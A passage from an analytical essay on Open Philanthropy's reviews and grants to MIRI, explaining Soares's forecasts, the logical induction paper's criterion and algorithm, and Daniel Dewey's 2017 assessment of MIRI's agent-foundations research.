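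Soares made two sets of forecasts about the technical advisers' verdicts. On importance for AI risk, he thought "bad" was most likely, at 45% for *Inductive Coherence* and 55% for the reflection paper, and the advisers' ratings were mostly low. On progress by MIRI's own standards, he thought "good" was most likely, at 45% and 50%. In the reviews Open Philanthropy published, one adviser called the reflection paper a meaningful step forward if the obstacle it addressed was real. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* thought it did little about faulty reasoning even on the same assumption. Soares also predicted that the advisers, except Christiano, would not feel they understood why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. The adviser on *Asymptotic Convergence* was "not entirely sure" what obstacles MIRI had in mind, and had to speculate.

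When MIRI announced the grant, it said the reviews mostly matched these predictions, which Soares had made with low confidence. That is a fair description of the general tone, but it leaves out the faulty proof and the praise for the reflection paper.

### Two papers apart and one left out

Open Philanthropy describes the five items it reviewed as some of MIRI's best work "according to MIRI". But Soares had meant *Asymptotic Convergence* and its companion paper to count as one of the five, and he thought only "a fairly peculiar person" would find *Asymptotic Convergence* really exciting by itself. He expected someone of the calibre of Scott Aaronson, a well-known complexity theorist, to be at least a little excited by the two together, and to call the work exciting but very preliminary.

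Reading the two papers together might not have changed the reviews much. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* knew that MIRI was having difficulty reconciling it with its companion. The adviser thought that difficulty was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself, but was still not very optimistic. The external reviewers' complaints about the running time and the proof would have applied either way.

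The missing fifth item was the paper on the "grain of truth" problem. Soares thought reviewers would find it a fair bit more impressive than the reflection paper or *Optimal Predictors*, and put the chance of "good" at 40% or more. The paper appeared that year at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue. Replying to a critic of its autumn fundraising appeal, MIRI said Open Philanthropy had chosen to exclude the only paper on offer that MIRI had written for publication and academic outreach.

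Open Philanthropy gave no reason for leaving out the grain-of-truth paper beyond its general preference for newer staff and for work without Christiano. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) guessed that a related paper on the foundations of game theory was missing because one of its authors was an Open Philanthropy adviser. That adviser was Christiano, who had co-written the earlier paper on reflective oracles, a tool the grain-of-truth paper also uses. He did not co-write the grain-of-truth paper itself, so a conflict of interest could explain its absence only indirectly.

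Soares later attributed the dispute to an honest miscommunication. He had meant his low forecasts as a warning that these papers were poor evidence of what MIRI could do, whoever read them. By his account, the funder's staff thought he meant that only the external reviews would be uninformative, and they gave the advisers' reviews considerable weight. Both sides' accounts can be true. MIRI lost its best chance of impressing an external reviewer, though Soares estimated that even this chance may have been slightly below 50%.

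### Unimpressed either way

MIRI also made a much stronger claim than the percentages. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI and other safety researchers. Beckstead had invited MIRI to suggest one, but Soares's published reply did not propose any replacement for the reviews.

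If MIRI was right, the reviews are almost worthless as evidence of progress. Their value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of an unimpressed review if MIRI had made real progress, divided by the chance of one if it had not. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1, and an unimpressed review should not change a reader's confidence in MIRI.

The forecasts cannot show that the ratio is near 1. Soares gave one set of chances for each paper and question, as Beckstead had asked, but estimating the ratio takes two sets, one assuming the paper was real progress and one assuming it was not. For example, Soares gave *Inductive Coherence* an 80% chance of a verdict other than "good". Suppose, for illustration, that he thought the paper had a 50% chance of being real progress. The 80% could then mean 80% in both cases, a ratio of 1, or it could be the average of 60%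 if the progress was real and 100% if it was not, a ratio of 0.6. One unimpressed review would fit the forecast equally well on either reading, but someone who had started at 50% would stay there on the first and drop to 37.5% on the second.

A defender of MIRI could answer that Soares believed in the work, so his 80% was in effect the chance of an unimpressed review given real progress. The chance of such a review without real progress is at most 100%, so the ratio for that review could not be below 0.8, and the review would be weak evidence at most. This assumes his 80% was right for papers that are real progress. Checking it would require papers that everyone already agreed were real progress, and whether *Inductive Coherence* was one of them is disputed.

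Soares also based his numbers on earlier peer reviews. He expected reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble earlier ones from IJCAI, a major AI conference, and generally expected nothing better than the reviews he had already forwarded to Beckstead. Someone who thought the papers were mediocre could have made much the same forecast from those reviews.

### Simple ideas that look obvious

In an email that Soares later published, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect good work to look unimpressive. MIRI shared excerpts from it with Open Philanthropy before the reviews. Yudkowsky thought progress in AI safety at that stage mostly meant thinking more clearly about what the problems were. One example was how to build an AI that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch. People joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch, but it takes some work to see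 that there is an open technical problem here. Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution that completely failed, and Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because anyone who had seen it would know that there was a problem to solve.

Yudkowsky expected the techniques eventually used in a safe AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. He predicted that a reviewer who had not spent five years struggling with the problem would read one and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He compared this with Judea Pearl's work on causal models, where the central idea is simple but Pearl proved many complicated things about it. Yudkowsky saw a difficult proof from MIRI as a sign that its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject they did not yet understand.

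A good definition often does look obvious once written down, but so do the results of weak research, so a reviewer who finds a result obvious hasn't shown which kind it is. And if a hard proof impresses a reviewer, as happened with the reflection paper, Yudkowsky's view lets MIRI treat that as a sign of confusion. Because his view can accommodate both responses, reviews can provide very little evidence against it.

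Cotton-Barratt argued more moderately that much of the value of MIRI's work might lie in giving problems a technical form, after which some are not technically hard to solve. The funder's comparison with an unsupervised graduate student therefore seemed "bemusingly unfair", and Cotton-Barratt wondered whether the reviewers had concentrated on the theorems. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the technical advisers, replied that they had not. The external reviewer who asked why anyone should care about the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* was questioning the theory, not the difficulty of the proofs. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the reviews had been at least significantly concerned with theory-building. This weakens Yudkowsky's defence too, because doubting that a definition captures the problem is a different complaint from finding the work too easy.

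Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, suggested in the same discussion that ideas in new fields generally develop in four stages. An idea starts as an inarticulate glimmer, becomes something its inventor can share with a few colleagues, then becomes work that many people find somewhat interesting without agreeing on its value, and only later wins general recognition. Salamon thought that nothing in AI safety had yet reached the last stage, and that good work could take years to get there. This slow progress is a better reason to discount a lukewarm review than the simplicity of the ideas. But Salamon also said that a good chunk of work at each stage turns out to be a mirage, so an idea that reviewers find only somewhat interesting may need more time or may be wrong.

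### What could count against the claim

MIRI's claim was about reviewers who had too little time, so one way to test it is to look at people who had more. The Open Philanthropy staff behind the grant remained unconvinced, including Dewey, who spent about 100 hours on the agenda. This counts against the claim, though Soares later took much of the blame. He said he discovered how badly he had explained some of his ideas only when Dewey wrote them up midway through the process.

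Cotton-Barratt had also seen MIRI's researchers repeatedly fail to explain something and then succeed more than a year later. The clearest case was decision theory, which Cotton-Barratt had thought pretty irrelevant to AI safety before seeing ways it could matter. Cotton-Barratt still treated a failed explanation as a reason for doubt, because natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. That seems right, because although one failure may be due to bad luck or bad teaching, those excuses become less believable with each long conversation that fails.

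The claim implies that reviewers mostly cannot recognise MIRI's better work, so a more favourable response to that work would also count against the claim. The critic of MIRI's fundraising appeal did not believe that experts needed so much help to see the value of the research, and thought the work was probably not very good. The critic bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of the research would be no more favourable, and lost. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years after an expert reviewer praised logical induction. If that reviewer could see the value of the result without long conversations with MIRI, reviewers can sometimes recognise progress, and their lack of enthusiasm for the earlier papers deserves more weight than MIRI gave it.

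## Logical induction and the review that preceded a larger grant

The reviewer was praising the result that MIRI had kept confidential during the 2016 review. Garrabrant and colleagues released it that September in a paper of more than 100 pages. Its central idea is to treat a probability as a price. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 30% must be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. If its probabilities are foolish, somebody else can make money by trading against it.

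Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used a similar idea to defend ordinary probability theory, arguing that anyone whose beliefs break its laws will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. In mathematics this standard is impossible to meet, because a bookmaker who knows the 87,653rd digit of pi can take money from anyone who doesn't. Only a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues relaxed the standard. They considered only opponents that can work out their bets reasonably quickly, and they allowed some losses, as long as no such opponent can win without limit while risking only a limited amount.

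### The criterion

The formal version needs four definitions:

- A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day. Pₙ(φ) is the price of statement φ on day n, from 0 to 1.
- A deductive process is a growing series of finite sets of statements, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. It represents what mathematicians have proved by each day. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
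- A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Tₙ sets how many shares of each statement to buy or sell on day n, given the prices up to and including that day. The amounts must vary continuously with the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out Tₙ in a time that grows only as a power of n.
- A world W labels every statement true or false. The plausible worlds on day n, written PC(Dₙ), are those that make everything in Dₙ true and respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not".

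Some of a trader's shares may not have paid out yet, so Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every plausible world. A trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

is bounded below but not above. Here W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the trader's net worth after day n, including cash, if W is the true world. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

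Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 11. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $5 by then, which is the most it could ever have lost. From day 11 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever settles. Suppose it buys 10 shares of one statement at 20 cents and 10 of another at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If mathematicians then prove that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither statement can be proved on its own.

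### The price of a 7

One example is a list of statements, each saying that a particular digit of pi is a 7. The digits are so far out that nobody can compute them until long after the market has priced the statements. The example assumes that one in ten of the statements is true and that no quick method can predict which.

If the market prices these statements at 5 cents, a patient trader can exploit it. One such trader buys a whole share at 6 cents or less, nothing at 8 cents or more, and a fraction in between, such as half a share at 7 cents. It never holds more than one unsettled share in total, which limits how much it can lose. After 1,000 settled bets at 5 cents, it has paid $50 and collected about $100, and it can continue forever. If the price stays too high, another trader can profit by selling. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach 10 cents in a logical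 inductor.

Another trader looks at the prices of all ten possible values of a single digit. If the prices add up to 90 cents, it buys one share of each value. One of the shares will pay $1, so the trader makes 10 cents without knowing anything about the digit. The total of the ten prices must therefore approach $1.

These two traders correspond to the two companion papers, whose methods MIRI had been unable to combine. The new criterion both implies inductive coherence and handles groups of linked statements, such as the repeated coin tosses that had rewarded a lucky gambler.

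The 10% figure depends on an assumption about pi. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan noted in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) that whether pi's digits are spread as evenly as random ones was a wide open problem. The theorem requires that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a set of positions where 7s are unusually common or rare. If such a method exists, a trader can use it, and the prices have to change.

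### How the algorithm meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one and then finds prices at which the combined trader cannot win much.

The algorithm lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day, and only the first n traders take part on day n. The algorithm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget, scaling down any trade that could lose more than the budget. It then adds the copies together, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b). The combined trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b, which is $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it makes a fixed fraction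 of that trader's bets and can lose at most $2 on the rest.

Suppose the algorithm raised each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowered it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices would not change under this adjustment. At those prices the trader either leaves a statement alone, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices to keep the trader's profit on day n to at most 2^−n dollars, which limits its total profit to $1. So the combined trader cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list.

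Continuity also protects the market from paradoxes. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". It is true at 49 cents and false at 50. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at or above 50 would profit at any price. A continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling without doing neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. This is how a logical inductor can have accurate probabilities about its own probabilities, and can mostly trust its future ones. MIRI wanted something like this for Vingean reflection.

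### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a good reasoner about logic. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed. This is the best reason to take the definition seriously, since a definition invented to fit a few examples would be unlikely to yield ten other properties. Of the remaining five, one is incompatible with properties the algorithm already has, and it is unclear whether the algorithm has another two. It clearly lacks efficiency and the ability to choose what to think about.

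Most of the guarantees concern only the long run. A market would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about any price in the first million days. A technical adviser had objected to *Inductive Coherence* on these grounds in 2016, and the objection applies equally to logical induction.

There is also no general way to compute how long the wait will be. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable statement and any price below $1, a deadline after which the statement would always cost more than that. Someone could then search for a proof of an arbitrary statement while checking whether its price had missed any of these deadlines. A provable statement would never miss one, but an unprovable statement eventually would, because its price settles below $1. The procedure would therefore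 determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no program can do. One external reviewer had suspected a similar limit for *Inductive Coherence*. This one is a theorem, and it applies to every logical inductor.

The algorithm is also extremely slow, partly because it finds its prices by brute force. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) called it "computable (though inefficient)", and Garrabrant and colleagues called the running time "abysmal". They compared it with Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable but resembles practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors. They suggested, but had not tested, trying the algorithm on a limited subject with very fast traders, and finding roughly stable prices by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks.

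Logical induction also left unsolved a problem in decision theory that was part of MIRI's own agenda. A deterministic program choosing between actions has to evaluate what would happen if it took an action that, as a matter of logic, it will not take. A logical inductor's price for the statement that the program takes that action falls to zero once the deductive process refutes it, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if the statement were true.

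### Reception in 2016 and 2017

Yuan's post appeared on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy, a week after MIRI announced the paper. Yuan was "excited about this circle of ideas", wanted mathematicians to pay more attention to it, and speculated that it might clarify the informal probabilistic arguments they make about difficult conjectures.

In the comments, the philosopher David Corfield was less satisfied. He was interested in how a mathematician comes to have a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, and the algorithm cannot concentrate on one conjecture. He thought that such beliefs depend heavily on analogy. Leonhard Euler, for example, treated (sin x)/x like an ordinary polynomial long before anyone could justify it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor will learn any analogy that amounts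 to a correlation between two lists of statements, if a program can write the lists out quickly. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take that form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

The paper also came up on Shtetl-Optimized, the blog of Scott Aaronson, whom Soares had named as the sort of person who might be a little excited by the two earlier papers. Garrabrant and colleagues thank Aaronson for comments and credit a 2013 essay of his with some of the inspiration, but that does not make him an advocate. The critic who bet against Carl Shulman counted the buzz around the paper as a promising sign, but noted that the bloggers were former MIRI staff or already within MIRI's sphere of influence.

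On 21 September 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues posted the paper to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive of research reports. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) then gave a shorter account without proofs. It appeared in the proceedings of Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. That was a sensible place for it, but not many machine-learning researchers would come across it there.

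### The review and the 2017 grant

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, compared with $500,000 for one year in 2016. It gave two main reasons for increasing its support sooner than it had expected.

One was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who met three criteria:

1. The researcher was interested in AI safety.
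2. At least one of the funder's close advisers rated the researcher as outstanding.
3. The machine-learning community generally regarded the researcher as outstanding.

The funder had previously found nobody who met these criteria to a comparable extent and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research.

The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. This reason is unrelated to the quality of MIRI's work, so the size of the increase does not measure the value of the review.

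The size of the grant had more to do with MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, and it made the increase conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

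Open Philanthropy said it would not generally offer a laboratory a comparable grant on the basis of such a review alone. It already had other reasons to support MIRI, including MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk and its history in the field. On balance, the opinions and arguments of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research".

Neither the funder nor MIRI named the reviewer or included the review in its announcement. The 2016 external reviewers were also anonymous, but Open Philanthropy published their reviews, so anyone could check the complaint about a faulty proof. In 2017 the public got only a description of the reviewer and a two-word verdict. The three criteria are good evidence of the reviewer's competence, but they do not show whether the reviewer admired the mathematics or expected it to make AI safer, how well the reviewer knew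 MIRI, or how many other people the funder had asked.

### What one enthusiast can show

The more readers a funder asks, the more likely it is to find an enthusiast, even if the work has no special merit. If each qualified reader has a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about such work, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast among 20 independent readers is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Suppose also that the chance rises to 20% if the work is extremely valuable. If the funder chose one reader in advance and that reader was enthusiastic, the likelihood ratio is 20/5, or 4. If it asked 20 readers and reported only that at least one was enthusiastic, the chance of that report is 99% if the work is extremely valuable and 64% otherwise, so the ratio is about 1.5. If it added that the other 19 were unmoved, the ratio would be about 0.15, and the result would count against the work.

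Open Philanthropy did not say how many people had read the paper on its behalf. In 2016 only Christiano and Dewey had reviewed logical induction, so the number may have been small. The calculation also assumes that readers react independently, but researchers in one field share training and hear one another's opinions, so the probability of finding an enthusiast by chance is somewhat lower than 64%. A review also contains arguments, which Open Philanthropy judged for itself, and it was still sceptical.

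The funder based the grant on the conclusion that there was now a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, given how different it was from other AI safety research. That modest conclusion did not require most experts to be enthusiastic, or the research to be likely to succeed. One excellent researcher's enthusiasm is much better evidence for it than for the claim that the work is probably important. That enthusiasm was also a counterexample to the view that no leading machine-learning researcher could see great value in the work.

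Even so, how the funder found its reviewer could determine whether the grant was worthwhile. Suppose the funder had started with a 2% chance that the research was extremely valuable, and that success would be worth 30 times the cost of the grant. The grant would then be worthwhile if the chance were above 3.3%. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises the 2% to about 7.5%, well above that threshold, while a ratio of 1.5 raises it only to about 3%, just below it. These numbers are invented, and Open Philanthropy published none of its own. But with numbers like these, a funder can sensibly make the grant while believing that the research will most likely achieve little.

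### Later grants

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money after 2017. In February 2019 it awarded $2,652,500 over two years, a figure that includes an addition made that November. It awarded another $7,703,750 in 2020. It also gave $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work. With the 2016 and 2017 grants, these total $14,756,250, which accounts for all of the "more than $14.7 million" that MIRI had received from the funder by July 2022. The 2020 grant made up over half of the total.

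Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of the 2019 grant much as it had before. It set the amount by combining the judgements of its committee for effective altruism support (effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good). It mentioned no new review of MIRI's research in its explanation, so the grant does not show that more machine-learning researchers had come to admire the work.

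## Daniel Dewey's 2017 argument from the shortage of advocates

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work, assessed HRAD in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). He had published it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, by early July 2017, about three months before Open Philanthropy announced its larger grant. He argued partly from the nature of the research and partly from how other people had received it. HRAD had won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising, and he counted this as evidence against it.

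Dewey agreed with much of what MIRI believed. He found AIXI, Solomonoff's predictor and causal decision theory unsatisfying as accounts of how an AI system should reason, for most, perhaps all, of MIRI's reasons. He also thought that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they can describe what it is doing well enough to be confident it is aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

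### From 25% to 10%

Dewey gave four estimates:

1. He put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25%.
2. Suppose that HRAD reached a high level of maturity and that people did relatively little other alignment research. He put the chance that it would then significantly help researchers build aligned AI, around the time when advanced AI first became possible, at about 20%.
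3. He was about 75% confident that other research, especially "learning to reason from humans", was more promising than HRAD.
4. Allowing for that other research, he lowered the 20% to about 10%, and this was the figure he thought should guide decisions.

Dewey put question marks after the 25% and the 75%. Colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of a draft. He published the essay without resolving those disagreements and warned that some of it was very likely miscalibrated or mistaken.

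The 25% came from doubts about the method. HRAD researchers look for axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, and they choose axioms that seem desirable in themselves or have desirable consequences. Dewey had found no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI was the closest to a finished example, and it did not seem to apply to real systems. He could imagine someone describing a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but the description might not help anyone work out how the network could fail. He also suspected, though he had gathered no evidence, that the axioms would take too much computation to apply and that any practical approximation would lose the properties that made them attractive.

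Soares replied in the comments, collected under his username in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*. He accepted the point about precedents in general but thought AIXI was a poor test, because it combines ideas already used in the field, such as tree search and complexity penalties, so a researcher who knows the parts learns little from the combination. His examples of useful basic theory were the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He expected a good model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way to Bayesian justifications in machine learning. Dewey answered that he was thinking more about this so that he could respond well.

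Soares's examples are good, but they support a more modest claim than the one Dewey doubted. Bayes's rule helps people design and criticise learning systems without completely describing any of them. Dewey had already allowed for this kind of help. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, and he thought that work on logical uncertainty might become one too. He considered this a much weaker case for HRAD than MIRI's own.

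Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, came closer to a real precedent with temporal logics, which computer scientists developed for programs in which several processes edit the same data. Such programs are notoriously hard to get right because the processes may overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. In a temporal logic, a designer can write a requirement such as "a process that wants a resource will eventually get it", and then design the program to meet it. The logic is very helpful even though it leaves out most of what matters about the program, including its speed and its interface. HRAD might give designers a similar list of requirements for part of an AI system. However, programmers had plenty of broken concurrent programs to learn from when they decided which requirements to write down, which weakens the comparison.

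Dewey thought that HRAD could get more evidence of this kind than it had. In a reply collected in *All of Daniel_Dewey's Comments + Replies*, he pointed out that AlphaGo, the Go program, estimates the results of game-tree calculations that would take too much computation to finish. This is logical uncertainty in practice, and a theory of logical uncertainty could perhaps show how such a program might fail. He had written in the essay that attempts like this were the most likely way for his 25% to rise.

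Dewey's estimates also give a rough idea of how much the shortage of advocates mattered to him. A fall from 25% to 20% takes the odds from 1 to 3 down to 1 to 4, so if the shortage explains the whole fall, its likelihood ratio is 0.75, which is weak evidence. The true ratio could be closer to 1, because a theory can apply to a system without significantly helping anyone, and this alone would make the second estimate lower than the first. It could also be further from 1, because the 25% may already reflect some of what the advisers had told him. Dewey did not break the estimates down, but the other research halved his figure, so it looks like the bigger consideration.

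### What the shortage was supposed to show

Dewey thought the unfavourable reviews of 2016 and the lack of strong advocates made HRAD less likely to be good basic science of AI. He would expect a reasonable number of outside researchers to recognise good basic science even if it was not to their usual taste. He also thought this evidence made HRAD less likely to apply to systems like those of 2017, because researchers would find it much more interesting if it did.

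The second inference is hard to fault. People who build AI systems have good reason to adopt a theory that makes those systems work better, and they had not adopted this one. But MIRI had never promised them much help. The inference counts against HRAD as safety research only if early advanced AI resembles the systems of 2017, which Dewey thought more likely the sooner advanced AI arrived. He also said that a large part of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would be quite different from those systems, and that he did not know how to get much evidence about HRAD's usefulness in that case.

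The inference about basic science has broader implications, since good basic science would be worth having whatever form advanced AI takes, but it also needs more support. Researchers can recognise good work only if they have seen it. One commenter, who had spent four years in machine learning, thought the field's response was not very informative because MIRI's work was "just not on people's radar". The commenter added that few researchers knew or understood the problems, and that MIRI's techniques were not in fashion. Dewey said there were "fewer" advocates than he would expect, but he gave neither the number he expected nor the number he had found. He said he was not sure how many it would take to change his mind, and that a lot would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

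### Could social causes explain it?

Dewey accepted that MIRI's place outside academia and its unusual way of writing about its work and motives explained some of the lack of interest, but he had three reasons for thinking they did not explain all of it.

Dewey began with the external reviewers of 2016, who had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. Some had called parts of the work novel and impressive, most notably the reflection paper. If the reviewers had been reacting to MIRI's style or status, he would have expected less accurate, less nuanced and more broadly dismissive reviews.

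This is a sensible test, and most of the reviews pass it. There were lapses; for example, the reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* credited the paper with a result about the digits of pi that it did not claim. A reader can also describe a paper's purpose accurately without having heard the best case for it, and Dewey was only moderately confident that social or communication problems had little influence on the external reviewers' opinions. The larger difficulty is that the funder had commissioned these people to read the papers. Their reviews show that style and status did not spoil the judgement of people who read the work, but they do not cover researchers who never open a paper because it comes from an unfamiliar organisation in Berkeley.

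Dewey's next reason was the assessment of the technical advisers, whom he considered among the best-qualified outsiders to judge MIRI's work. He had talked with them at much greater length, and was significantly more confident that their views came from technical knowledge and research taste. He called their assessment "probably the single biggest data point" behind this part of his argument.

Dai, a long-standing participant in discussions of MIRI's research, objected to the choice of advisers. All four had a background in machine learning or by then favoured an approach to alignment based on it, and two of them (Christiano and Amodei) worked at OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, it did not seem to have consulted anyone similarly inclined to be critical, such as an HRAD researcher. Dai thought this looked bad for a funder trying to avoid blind spots.

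Another commenter, speaking personally and not for the funder, answered that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and gradually moved towards machine learning. The commenter was critical of deep learning and still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea, but agreed that Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the grant did not reflect well on the funder. Dai replied by listing people who had discussed MIRI's research problems on the Agent Foundations Forum, a site for that research, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski, Vadim Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Demski and Benson-Tilsen had since joined MIRI but did not work there when the funder made its 2016 grant.

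The people on Dai's list would not have made a neutral panel either. People who spend their spare time on logical uncertainty mostly do so because they think it matters, and Kosoy had written one of the five items under review. Any group that knows the work well will include many people who chose to learn it, and excluding them would leave the group less informed. Christiano's view is useful evidence because he started out enthusiastic and came to prefer something else, while remaining the most favourable of the four advisers, but he is only one person. The four had written a paper together and shared an outlook, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers would be.

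The same few people also influenced several parts of the essay. Dewey cited his advisers' opinion that HRAD was especially unlikely to apply to systems like today's, and relied on their assessment again when he discounted social explanations. He also based his view of the rival approach heavily on Christiano's writing. A reader who treats these as separate arguments will count some of the same judgement more than once.

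Dewey's remaining reason was that good researchers had taken up some of the other topics MIRI had proposed, so its reputation and prose style had evidently not stopped them. Researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley were publishing on corrigibility and on value specification, the problem of giving a system the right goals. Dewey's advisers had consistently found these topics more promising than HRAD. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had made the value alignment problem a central theme of his work.

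This is the best of the three reasons because the same organisation proposed both sets of topics, in the same style and often in the same documents, yet researchers took up only one set. A general prejudice against MIRI would have reduced interest in both.

Causes other than merit could still explain why some of MIRI's problems drew more interest than others. A student who already knows reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can begin on value specification by asking what happens when the reward is wrong. Few people have the background to start on work like the reflection paper. Researchers could also apply their own methods to the problems they borrowed from MIRI, but logical uncertainty offered less scope for that in 2017. Because MIRI preferred neglected topics, its favourites would also be less popular than the others even if they were equally good.

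By 2017, though, MIRI had been publishing on these problems for several years, so researchers had time to take them up. Dewey's conclusion therefore still holds after the comparison with corrigibility, but in a weaker form. Dislike of MIRI cannot be the main reason for the lack of interest in HRAD, though the difficulty of the subject might be.

### Decision theory and the philosophers

Dewey himself described a case that seemed to contradict his argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet it had won significantly fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would expect of very promising work. He attributed the shortage to social dynamics and poor communication.

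Dewey thought it plausible in advance that AI researchers, like philosophers, could overlook good work from MIRI. But he had evidence in favour of the decision theory and nothing comparable for the rest of HRAD. He had talked to a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory, he knew of no good objections to it, and he gave a little weight to his own assessment.

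Dewey was consistent in that he sided both times with the few people he knew to have studied the work closely. They were impressed by the decision theory but not by HRAD, so he discounted everyone else's silence about the first and counted it against the second. His conclusions therefore depend almost entirely on these close readers, and the number of advocates in the wider field adds little. Decision theory was also on his own list of HRAD topics, so the shortage of advocates had been misleading in the one part of HRAD where he thought he had good independent evidence of quality. He could fairly reply that good philosophy may not make AI any safer.

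The work had drawn some interest from philosophers. Soares said in 2016 that MIRI's approach had attracted a lot of interest among professional decision theorists at a conference in Cambridge the year before, and another commenter, an academic writing as Sean_o_h, had heard the same from people in the field. But Gregory Lewis, the critic who lost the bet with Carl Shulman, wrote that MIRI had widely promoted its earlier decision theories and that they had then remained obscure.

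The later version is functional decision theory. A person who follows it chooses the output of their decision procedure that would have the best results, counting its effects wherever the same procedure is run or accurately predicted. A program that follows the theory would therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy. Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, and Soares defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which appeared in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most selective journals.

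Their title comes from an old puzzle. Death has predicted whether a man will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting in the predicted city. If the man decides to flee, he has reason to believe Death is in Aleppo, so a causal decision theorist would want him to stay. Once he decides to stay, the theorist would want him to flee for the same reason. Levinstein and Soares argue that Death will be waiting wherever the man's reasoning leads him, so he should stay in Damascus and save the cost of the trip.

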